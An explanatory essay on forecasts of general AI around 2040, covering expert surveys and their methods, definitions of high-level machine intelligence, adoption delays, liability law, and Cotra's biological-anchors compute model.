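# Forecasts of General AI Around 2040: How They Are Made, How Uncertain They Are, and What They Mean for Liability Law

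## What it means to say that general AI will arrive by 2040

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Several companies say they aim to build it. Researchers have guessed at its date since the 1950s, some independently and some in surveys. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one such survey in 2012 and 2013. Their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave general AI an even chance of existing by 2040. The research group AI Impacts runs a separate series of surveys. The latest, answered in December 2024, gives general AI an even chance of existing by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

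The two numbers measure different things, even though they seem to agree. To interpret either one, readers need to know what the machine must be able to do, how sure the forecasters are, and whether the date is when such a machine will exist or when it will be in common use.

### What counts as general AI

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", as quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. AI Impacts uses the same term for a stricter standard. In its surveys, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.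 Respondents had to leave aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Because the definition includes price, a machine that did all of a lawyer's work at twice a lawyer's fee would not qualify. HLMI now usually has this stricter meaning.

AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. In the 2023 survey they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap that Grace and colleagues cannot explain. A reference to "the AI Impacts date" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies tasks or occupations.

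The blogger Scott Alexander sets a lower bar in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition excludes electricians' work and most of nursing, and an AI could meet it while being unable to do a tenth of office jobs.

The forecast date for general AI can depend heavily on whether the definition requires it to handle 90% or 99% of human tasks. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans were then paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of them. The median forecast for a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% was 25 years, or about 2043. For 99%, it was 50 years, or about 2068. The two questions differed only in the threshold, so raising it from 90% to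 99% added 25 years, as long as the median answers implied AI would take to get from 21.5% to 90%.

If general AI is defined loosely enough, it has already arrived. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, describing AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 22.3% of them answered that it already exists. A poll this small is weak evidence about the whole field, but it does show that some working researchers are willing to apply the term to today's systems.

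Some forecasters define their milestone by one occupation instead of by generality. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) puts its expected arrival in 2027. A system could pass this test and still be unable to wire a house. Forecasters care about this milestone because such a system would speed up research on everything else.

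### A date stands for a spread of dates

A serious forecast of general AI assigns a probability to its arrival in each coming year, with some probability left for "never". Adding these up year by year gives the chance that general AI will have arrived by a given year. The year in which that chance reaches 50% is the 50% date, and headlines usually report only that date.

Alexander puts the chance of general AI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers all later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. A straight line between the 2034 and 2045 points gives about 64% by 2040. On that estimate, there is still more than one chance in three that general AI will not have arrived by 2040, even though his 50% date is 2034.

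Suppose another forecaster gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2036. She and Alexander share a 50% date, but he gives general AI a one in four chance of arriving by 2027, which she would consider very unlikely. A newspaper that reported only the 50% date would miss this difference.

The curve has a long right tail because arrival could be delayed indefinitely but cannot come earlier than now. Alexander gives fairly concrete reasons for delay. AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less to train on. It may need a kind of continuous memory that present systems only imitate. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, may slow progress more than he thinks. For dates past 2045, his main reason is that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", though he also gives some weight to capable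 people who expect slow progress. AI could arrive earlier through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He also writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to the later of its members' dates. Those forecasters have since moved to 2027, so his June figures rely on forecasts they no longer hold.

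Forecasters also disagree with one another. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years that no early answer could offset. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts answers, merging the questions on tasks and occupations. The median expert in his analysis gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. However, a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the probability curve, even where space is short, rather than the 50% year alone.

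Most of these dates are also conditional. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks a major war or a treaty against such systems is a realistic possibility has reason to expect general AI somewhat later than the published dates.

### Existing is not the same as being in use

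Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of general AI into stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, firms build it into products and routines that many people rely on. Later still, its effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

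The AI Impacts dates belong at the start of this sequence, or before it. The instruction to respondents was "Think feasibility, not adoption". In the survey's questions about single tasks, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Sarma and colleagues wrongly write in their summary that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and the human authors checked it.) Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have made the same mistake.

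Alexander estimates the length of the delay, or "diffusion gap", from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which he reckons took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and halves that because AI has so far spread faster. A general AI could also shorten the gap by doing much of the installation work itself. Nearly all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years reflects possible regulation, although he notes that regulators have delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

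The historical evidence is mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first adoption. They also cite ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because opening an account is a much smaller step than handing over a job to AI.

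On Alexander's numbers, AGI will more likely than not exist before 2040, but it will also more likely than not still be doing less than half of knowledge work that year. He expects AI that is clearly smarter than the best humans in most fields within about four years of AGI, sooner than the ten years he expects diffusion to take. If he is right, the most powerful systems will appear while ordinary ones are still spreading, and a serious accident could happen before these systems are widely used.

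### Three meanings of "conservative"

People usually call a forecast "conservative" when its date is late, so 2060 is a more conservative estimate than 2035. The word suggests that any error in a late date will be on the prudent side, but recent experience gives little support for that. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. However, 18 months is a short test, and a forecaster who underestimates next year's systems could still be right about when AI will be able to do the last few per cent of human tasks.

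A method can also be conservative by assuming no breakthrough and only extending what already works. Such a method can still give an early date. Alexander argues this way for the early end of his range. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that AI systems can complete. That length has been growing exponentially, and the trend reaches human level near the early end of his schedule. Self-improvement would add to this trend. For someone who believes that general AI needs a breakthrough, as 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll did, the same assumption gives a very late date or none.

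Planners use the word in yet another way. A conservative engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest load it might plausibly carry, with little regard for the average load. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for general AI in the same way. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, even if they consider it unlikely, because it is plausible, would have grave consequences and would require preparation.

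For a safety planner, the cautious assumption is therefore an early date. Suppose a legislature proposes a law at the end of 2026 and the law first applies five years later. If we draw a straight line between the first two points on Alexander's curve, there is about a two in five chance that general AI arrives before the law applies, even though the law would apply before the 50% date of 2034. An investor who has borrowed money in the hope of early profits from general AI faces the opposite risk, so for him the cautious assumption is a late date.

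Preparing early also carries risks, because a rule written for machines that do not yet exist may fit them badly and do a lot of harm. Sarma and colleagues accept that the right time to act depends on how the harm from acting too early compares with the harm from acting too late. They would adjust labour and education policy in response to observed effects, but would tie safety measures to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it.

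### Liability, and why it needs a date

Liability law decides who pays when someone suffers harm. The date when general AI arrives matters to it because rules take years to make, so work on a rule meant to be in force by then has to begin well before. The date also matters because claims expire, and a person whose injury comes to light too late can no longer bring one.

The ordinary form of liability is negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Much depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of this kind, and forecasts can affect the answer. In 2016 the AI Impacts 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away, so a developer of that time could more easily argue that a harm was unforeseeable than one who has read that a superhuman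 AI researcher may be a year away. But a developer can expect a powerful machine without foreseeing the particular kind of harm it does, and a court will ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable.

Under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm but does not have to prove fault. Legal systems typically reserve this rule for activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting. Where it applies, the practical worry becomes whether the defendant or an insurer can pay.

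Product liability makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products. In Europe it is largely strict, while American states mix strict rules with tests that resemble negligence. In some places, a producer can raise a development-risk defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge at the relevant time. The date also matters to this defence, because a defect that nobody could have discovered in 2026 may be well known by 2034.

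Such claims are subject to two time limits. A limitation period commonly starts when the injured person knows, or ought to know, of the harm and who caused it. A long-stop period starts when the product goes on the market, and no claim can be brought after it ends, even if the harm has not yet appeared. If the long-stop is ten years and a general AI system goes on sale in 2034, the right to sue over the version first sold ends in 2044. If the system spreads at the pace of Alexander's median, it will be doing half of all knowledge work at about the same time.

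## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2024

### Where "2040 to 2050" comes from

Writers who report that experts expect general AI "between 2040 and 2050" are usually repeating the abstract of Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which gives that range for the date by which general AI has a 50% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom sent the same online questionnaire to four groups, whose median answers ran from 2040 to 2050. The range therefore seems to reflect differences between the groups rather than a margin of error.

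Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Participants in a 2011 meeting in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists, often critical of large claims about easy progress. Those at two Oxford meetings in December 2012 mostly did technical work and believed the field should return to the goal of general AI. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and to the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

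| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Oxford conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates in the table are medians. The combined 50% date of 2040 matches that of the Oxford group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other groups gave 2048 or 2050. Averaging the four groups' medians with equal weight gives 2047. Nobody knows what share of "the experts" each group represents, so 2047 is no more correct than 2040, but the earlier date depends considerably on who was most willing to answer.

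When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the Oxford group chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer. None of the most-cited authors chose it.

Respondents read the definition of HLMI, assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and picked the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They could also tick "never". Seven people did so for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Counting them as infinitely late would barely change the median of 2040 for the 50% chance, but it would probably push the median for the 90% chance past 2075. In a separate question, 17.8% of respondents said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Only 4.1% ticked "never" for the 50% chance, so some people must have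 either named a year for HLMI despite thinking no method would contribute to it or skipped the question.

People who think the whole idea is confused may not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, they picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by email to respond. Three did. The two most-cited authors among them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from Thessaloniki expected it later. Three answers are far too few to show whether most non-respondents agreed with those who replied.

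Answers can vary greatly with the audience and the question. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked how soon machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much higher bar than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, which probably explains much of the difference from surveys that asked about jobs.

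### From one person's answer to a group's date

AI Impacts tried to fix the worst of these sampling problems by writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences and, from 2023, in a leading journal. In the 2023 round, it found email addresses for 20,066 authors from six venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses. The invitation was deliberately vague so that it would not especially attract people with strong views about the future of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives the wording as "the future of AI progress" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method.

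AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and assigns respondents to them at random. It asks half of them how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For most other milestones, the longest period is 50 years. AI Impacts used 40 by mistake in an earlier round and kept it so that the rounds would remain comparable.

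Each respondent has now given three points on a probability curve. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, a common choice for waiting times. It gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The shape *k* controls how long the curve stays low before it rises, the scale θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), which describes an event that, until it happens, has the same chance of happening each year. Two parameters cannot usually match three answers exactly, so the curve passes close to them. The curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent an answer of "never". AI Impacts replaces such answers with 100 million years.

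AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year, and publishes the year in which that average reaches 50%. Suppose two people answered at the end of 2024, one with a 50% date of 2035 and the other with 2100, and both curves have *k* equal to 1. The midpoint of their dates is about 2067, but their average curve reaches 50% in about 2049, when the first person's probability is near 80% and the second's near 20%. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the dates, so their results would differ somewhat from those of AI Impacts even if the same people had answered the same question.

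The curve can also produce dates that no respondent considered. A respondent in the fixed-years half in 2023 might give full automation of labour a 4% chance within 10 years, 9% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* equal to 1 fits those answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 155 years, in 2178, although the respondent gave no estimate for any year after 2073. A different type of curve through the same three points could reach 50% many decades earlier or later.

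### Four rounds and a moving date

| Answers given | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | after 2121 | over 60 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sources differ on whether the 2022 survey's forecast was 2059 or 2060. AI Impacts first published 2059. While preparing the next survey, it changed some code and improved its data cleaning, and the same answers then gave 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote. Press reports often still use 2059.

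The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, which might have brought in people with different views. But Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to everyone else, so the researchers themselves seem to have changed their minds.

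It is less clear what the respondents changed their minds about. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these questions appeared in both rounds. Their 50% dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The 13-year jump could mostly reflect a change of mood, but it could also reflect a belief that progress in general is faster, which should move a distant date by more years than a near one. The 10% date for HLMI, which is nearer, moved by just two years, from 2029 to 2027.

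The direction of past revisions is another reason for caution about the most recent date. Forecasters who have already taken all the available evidence into account should be as likely to revise their date later as earlier, but the researchers have revised theirs earlier all three times. Three revisions are weak evidence, particularly as the first was tiny and the other two may both be reactions to the same surprise. Still, they give some reason to expect that the next survey will produce a date before 2042.

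### Asking for years or for probabilities

In 2023, the half of respondents asked for years put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040, while the half asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The form of the question produced this gap, which is too large to be due to differences of opinion between two randomly assigned groups of that size. Earlier rounds show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives the more accurate answer, and they weight the two equally to get a combined date of 2047.

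A possible explanation is that respondents treat the years in the question as a guide to which dates are plausible. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may spread their probability across those dates, while someone asked to name a year may start from their own idea of when HLMI will arrive. AI Impacts has not tested this explanation.

The effect matters for any comparison with Müller and Bostrom, who only asked people to supply years. On that form of the question, their respondents said 2040 in 2012 and 2013, and the AI Impacts respondents said 2040 in 2023. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since AI Impacts sets a much stricter standard for HLMI and combines its answers differently. If anything, researchers in 2023 expected a harder achievement by the same year, so the data don't support the popular story that experts used to say 2040 and then became more cautious and said 2047.

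Respondents also find this kind of question difficult. In 2023, 196 of them gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. AI Impacts removed those answers.

### Tasks and occupations, 56 years apart

Forecasts differ much more between HLMI and full automation of labour than between the two forms of question. In the December 2024 round, the dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, although the two targets are nearly the same. AI Impacts again gives the HLMI and full-automation questions to random subsets of respondents, so the later date does not come from a more sceptical group.

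Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, without choosing between them:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. For this to add half a century or more, researchers would have to think a civilisation-wide setback very likely, and nothing else in the survey suggests that they do.
- Respondents may think of occupations as involving physical work and of tasks as something done on a computer. Their own answers count against this. Before giving a date for full automation, they had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The largest category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77. Manual trades do not appear in the top five categories.
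- Some people may have given dates for adoption instead of feasibility. Adoption could easily take decades longer, so this may explain part of the gap.
- The order of the questions may matter. People who answer about full automation have just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and have then tried to think of the hardest job of all. People who answer about HLMI get no such warm-up.

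The last of these looks the most plausible, because it also fits how people tend to judge broad categories. They agree more easily that machines will do "every task" by some date when they think in the abstract than when they picture a particular surgeon. The fitted curve probably also adds to the gap. In 2023 the 50% date for full automation was 93 years away, but people in the fixed-years half answered only about the next 50 years, so their 50% date comes largely from the shape of the gamma distribution.

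The gap between the two questions' dates has shrunk in each round since 2022, from 104 years to 69 and then to 56. Adamczewski avoided choosing between the dates by merging the questions, but whatever confusion produced the gap also affects his merged curve.

### Who does not answer

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. Some critics distrust any survey with a response rate that low, especially on a subject where people who find the questions silly can ignore the invitation. Grace and colleagues reply that the rate is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Although the response rate is typical, the people who did not respond may hold different views from those who did.

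The better defence is to check which groups are over- or underrepresented and how that would shift the date. Researchers whose undergraduate degree was from a university in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, so a representative sample would give a slightly earlier date. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI were probably keener to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on that group's share.

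Respondents rarely skipped questions once they had started. The question they skipped most often, at 10%, was about when AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

A more serious gap concerns researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, who see the newest systems months before anyone else. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts thinks these researchers are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round.

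Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, suggest what the surveys may be missing. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference, and the interviewees generally disagreed about dates. But if company researchers also expect general AI sooner, the survey dates are too late as a summary of the whole field's views.

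Whether those dates are also too late as forecasts is a separate question. Company researchers know more about current systems, but they have also chosen to work on them and often own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Both their knowledge and their interests would lead them to expect such progress. Outside forecasters have less of this knowledge and less at stake, and Portfolio.hu reports that the median expert on one standing panel, LEAP, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do.

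### The December 2024 round

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes AI Impacts' latest survey. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 people who answered its previous one. The details in the press come from Portfolio.hu. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 of them responded, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

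AI Impacts published the researchers' December 2024 answers 21 months later, in September 2026. In the meantime, others had to rely on the previous round. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the most recent date from a large expert survey, although more than a thousand researchers had supplied the answers behind the 2042 date over a year earlier.

The 21-month delay is a weakness because the forecast date moved by 13 years between one round and the next. The 2042 figure comes from researchers who had not yet seen any of the systems released in 2025 or 2026. It is still the best available measure of opinion among researchers who publish in the field, and it is more comparable with earlier rounds than any newer poll is.

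The poll that the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026 is much more recent but provides much weaker evidence. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, as Playtech reports. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Taken at face value, two thirds of these researchers expect AGI by 2031 or think it already exists. However, the poll had only 103 respondents, so the 22.3% is 23 people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could count as a researcher, even if the paper had not been peer-reviewed. The poll also used a looser definition than HLMI and asked when respondents expect AGI, but not how likely they think it is. The gap between 2042 and 2031 therefore doesn't show that researchers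 have changed their opinions since 2024.

### Do AI researchers forecast well?

AI researchers know a great deal about AI but have no special training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which experts did poorly at predicting events in their own field. They also argue that the average of many guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are bad. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that people share. Researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches, and the sudden shift of 2023 suggests that many of them are right or wrong together.

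AI researchers underestimate how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, 44% said their view on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive differed "not much" from that of the typical AI researcher, and only 10% said it differed a lot. But Adamczewski's reanalysis showed that answers to the same survey varied so widely that many of these researchers cannot be close to the typical view.

The oldest forecasts are now old enough to check. In about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years. They label these figures as percentages, but the full set adds up to only 62, so the figures may be numbers of people. On either reading, the most common answer was more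 than 50 years, which was right. Those who said 20 years expected human-level machines in about 1992 and were wrong, as were six people at the Dartmouth conference in 2006 who thought that machines might simulate all of human intelligence within ten years.

Early optimists gave the field a bad reputation for forecasting. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

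If researchers always say "25 years", their answers contain no information about AI. The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that researchers no longer do this. People who said "25 years" in every round would have given 2041 in 2016 and 2049 in 2024, which is eight years later. The date researchers actually gave moved 19 years earlier over the same period, to 2042. They may be wrong about that date, but they are changing their forecasts in response to something.

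The so-called Maes–Garreau law holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before the end of their own lives. If this were true of general AI, older researchers would give earlier dates than younger ones. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of this in the predictions they collected. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors were older than the average academic, yet their median date was 2050, ten years later than the Oxford group's. A 60-year-old who chose 2050 in 2013 would have to live to 97 to see it. This is only slight evidence against the law, because just 29 of the most-cited authors replied.

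Many early forecasters expected too much, but more recent errors have tended to go in the other direction. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on general AI gave a machine an even chance of passing a third-grade exam, meant for nine-year-olds, by 2030. Language models were passing much harder exams by 2023, so even these enthusiasts for general AI had expected progress to be too slow. Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of recent progress, described above, also found that AI experts had expected too little. The record therefore does not show a constant bias that a reader could correct for by adding or subtracting a few years.

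The 39 task forecasts from 2023 will provide a much better test, because most of them have 50% dates before 2034. Some of the later dates already look odd together. Researchers expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 2040, two years before it could research and write a high-quality paper in their own field. They expected machines to produce publishable mathematical theorems by 2045 and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, three years after their date for HLMI, when machines would be better than people at every task. Both dates could be right, because a machine could in principle be better than every human mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. But their order suggests that respondents did not work out the HLMI date by considering when machines would be able to do the hardest tasks.

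Good short-term forecasts would not settle when general AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the events of 2025 slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about what AI will do next year can still disagree by decades about general AI, because they disagree about how much will be left to do after the next few years of progress.

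## Biological anchors: a compute model with a median of 2040

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it would take to train a sufficiently capable model, and when a developer could afford them. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

Her target was "transformative AI", which she defined in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast as AI that would make economic growth ten times faster. The economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In 2020 she imagined this would take a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Such a model would be close to general AI, except that it would not do physical work.

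Cotra published the work as a draft. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the main graphs on social media.

### Six estimates of the compute needed

Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation it took to produce one. It is unclear which computation to count, so she makes six estimates, which she calls biological anchors. Each gives the training compute that a developer using the methods of 2020 would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary of the draft, gives these medians and weights:

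| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Feedback takes between a second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
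| Neural network, long tasks | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's estimated operations per second by the roughly one billion seconds in 32 years. According to Epoch AI, the resulting estimate was about 10²⁷ FLOP, which seemed far too low because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. It would also have meant a substantial chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative. Cotra settled on a higher median and gave the anchor little weight.

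The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search for a good brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that they had, on average, the computing power of a nematode worm. The resulting compute estimate is about 10¹⁷ times what Google used to train PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022.

The other four anchors start from the brain's processing speed, and the genome anchor also takes its number of parameters from biology. To get from speed to training compute, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

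C = f × h × D

Here *f* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in that time. *D* is the number of data points the model must learn from, which rises with its number of parameters (adjustable values). The effective horizon *h* is how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about one second for a model learning to predict the next word, but might be months for one learning to plan research projects.

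Because *h* is a multiplier, training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times more compute. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her model, since the right value could lie anywhere between one second and a billion seconds.

The weights add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

### Finding the year when training becomes affordable

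Developers can afford more computation when they spend more or when each dollar buys more FLOP. Better algorithms help in a different way, by reducing the number of operations needed for the same performance. Cotra made an assumption about each of these trends:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
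- The compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Its total fall is limited to a factor of between 100 and 100,000.

The genome anchor requires 10³³ FLOP. Cotra assumed that this requirement would halve every three years and fall by at most a factor of 1,000. Her draft priced 10¹⁷ FLOP at one dollar in 2020. In this example, the largest training run of 2025 costs a round $1 billion.

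| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending | FLOP a developer can afford | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10³² |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.9 × 10³¹ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10³¹ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 9.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 2041 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | $256 billion | 8.6 × 10³⁰ | 7.8 × 10³⁰ |

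In 2025 the developer can afford little more than a millionth of what is necessary. By 2041 it can afford all of it.

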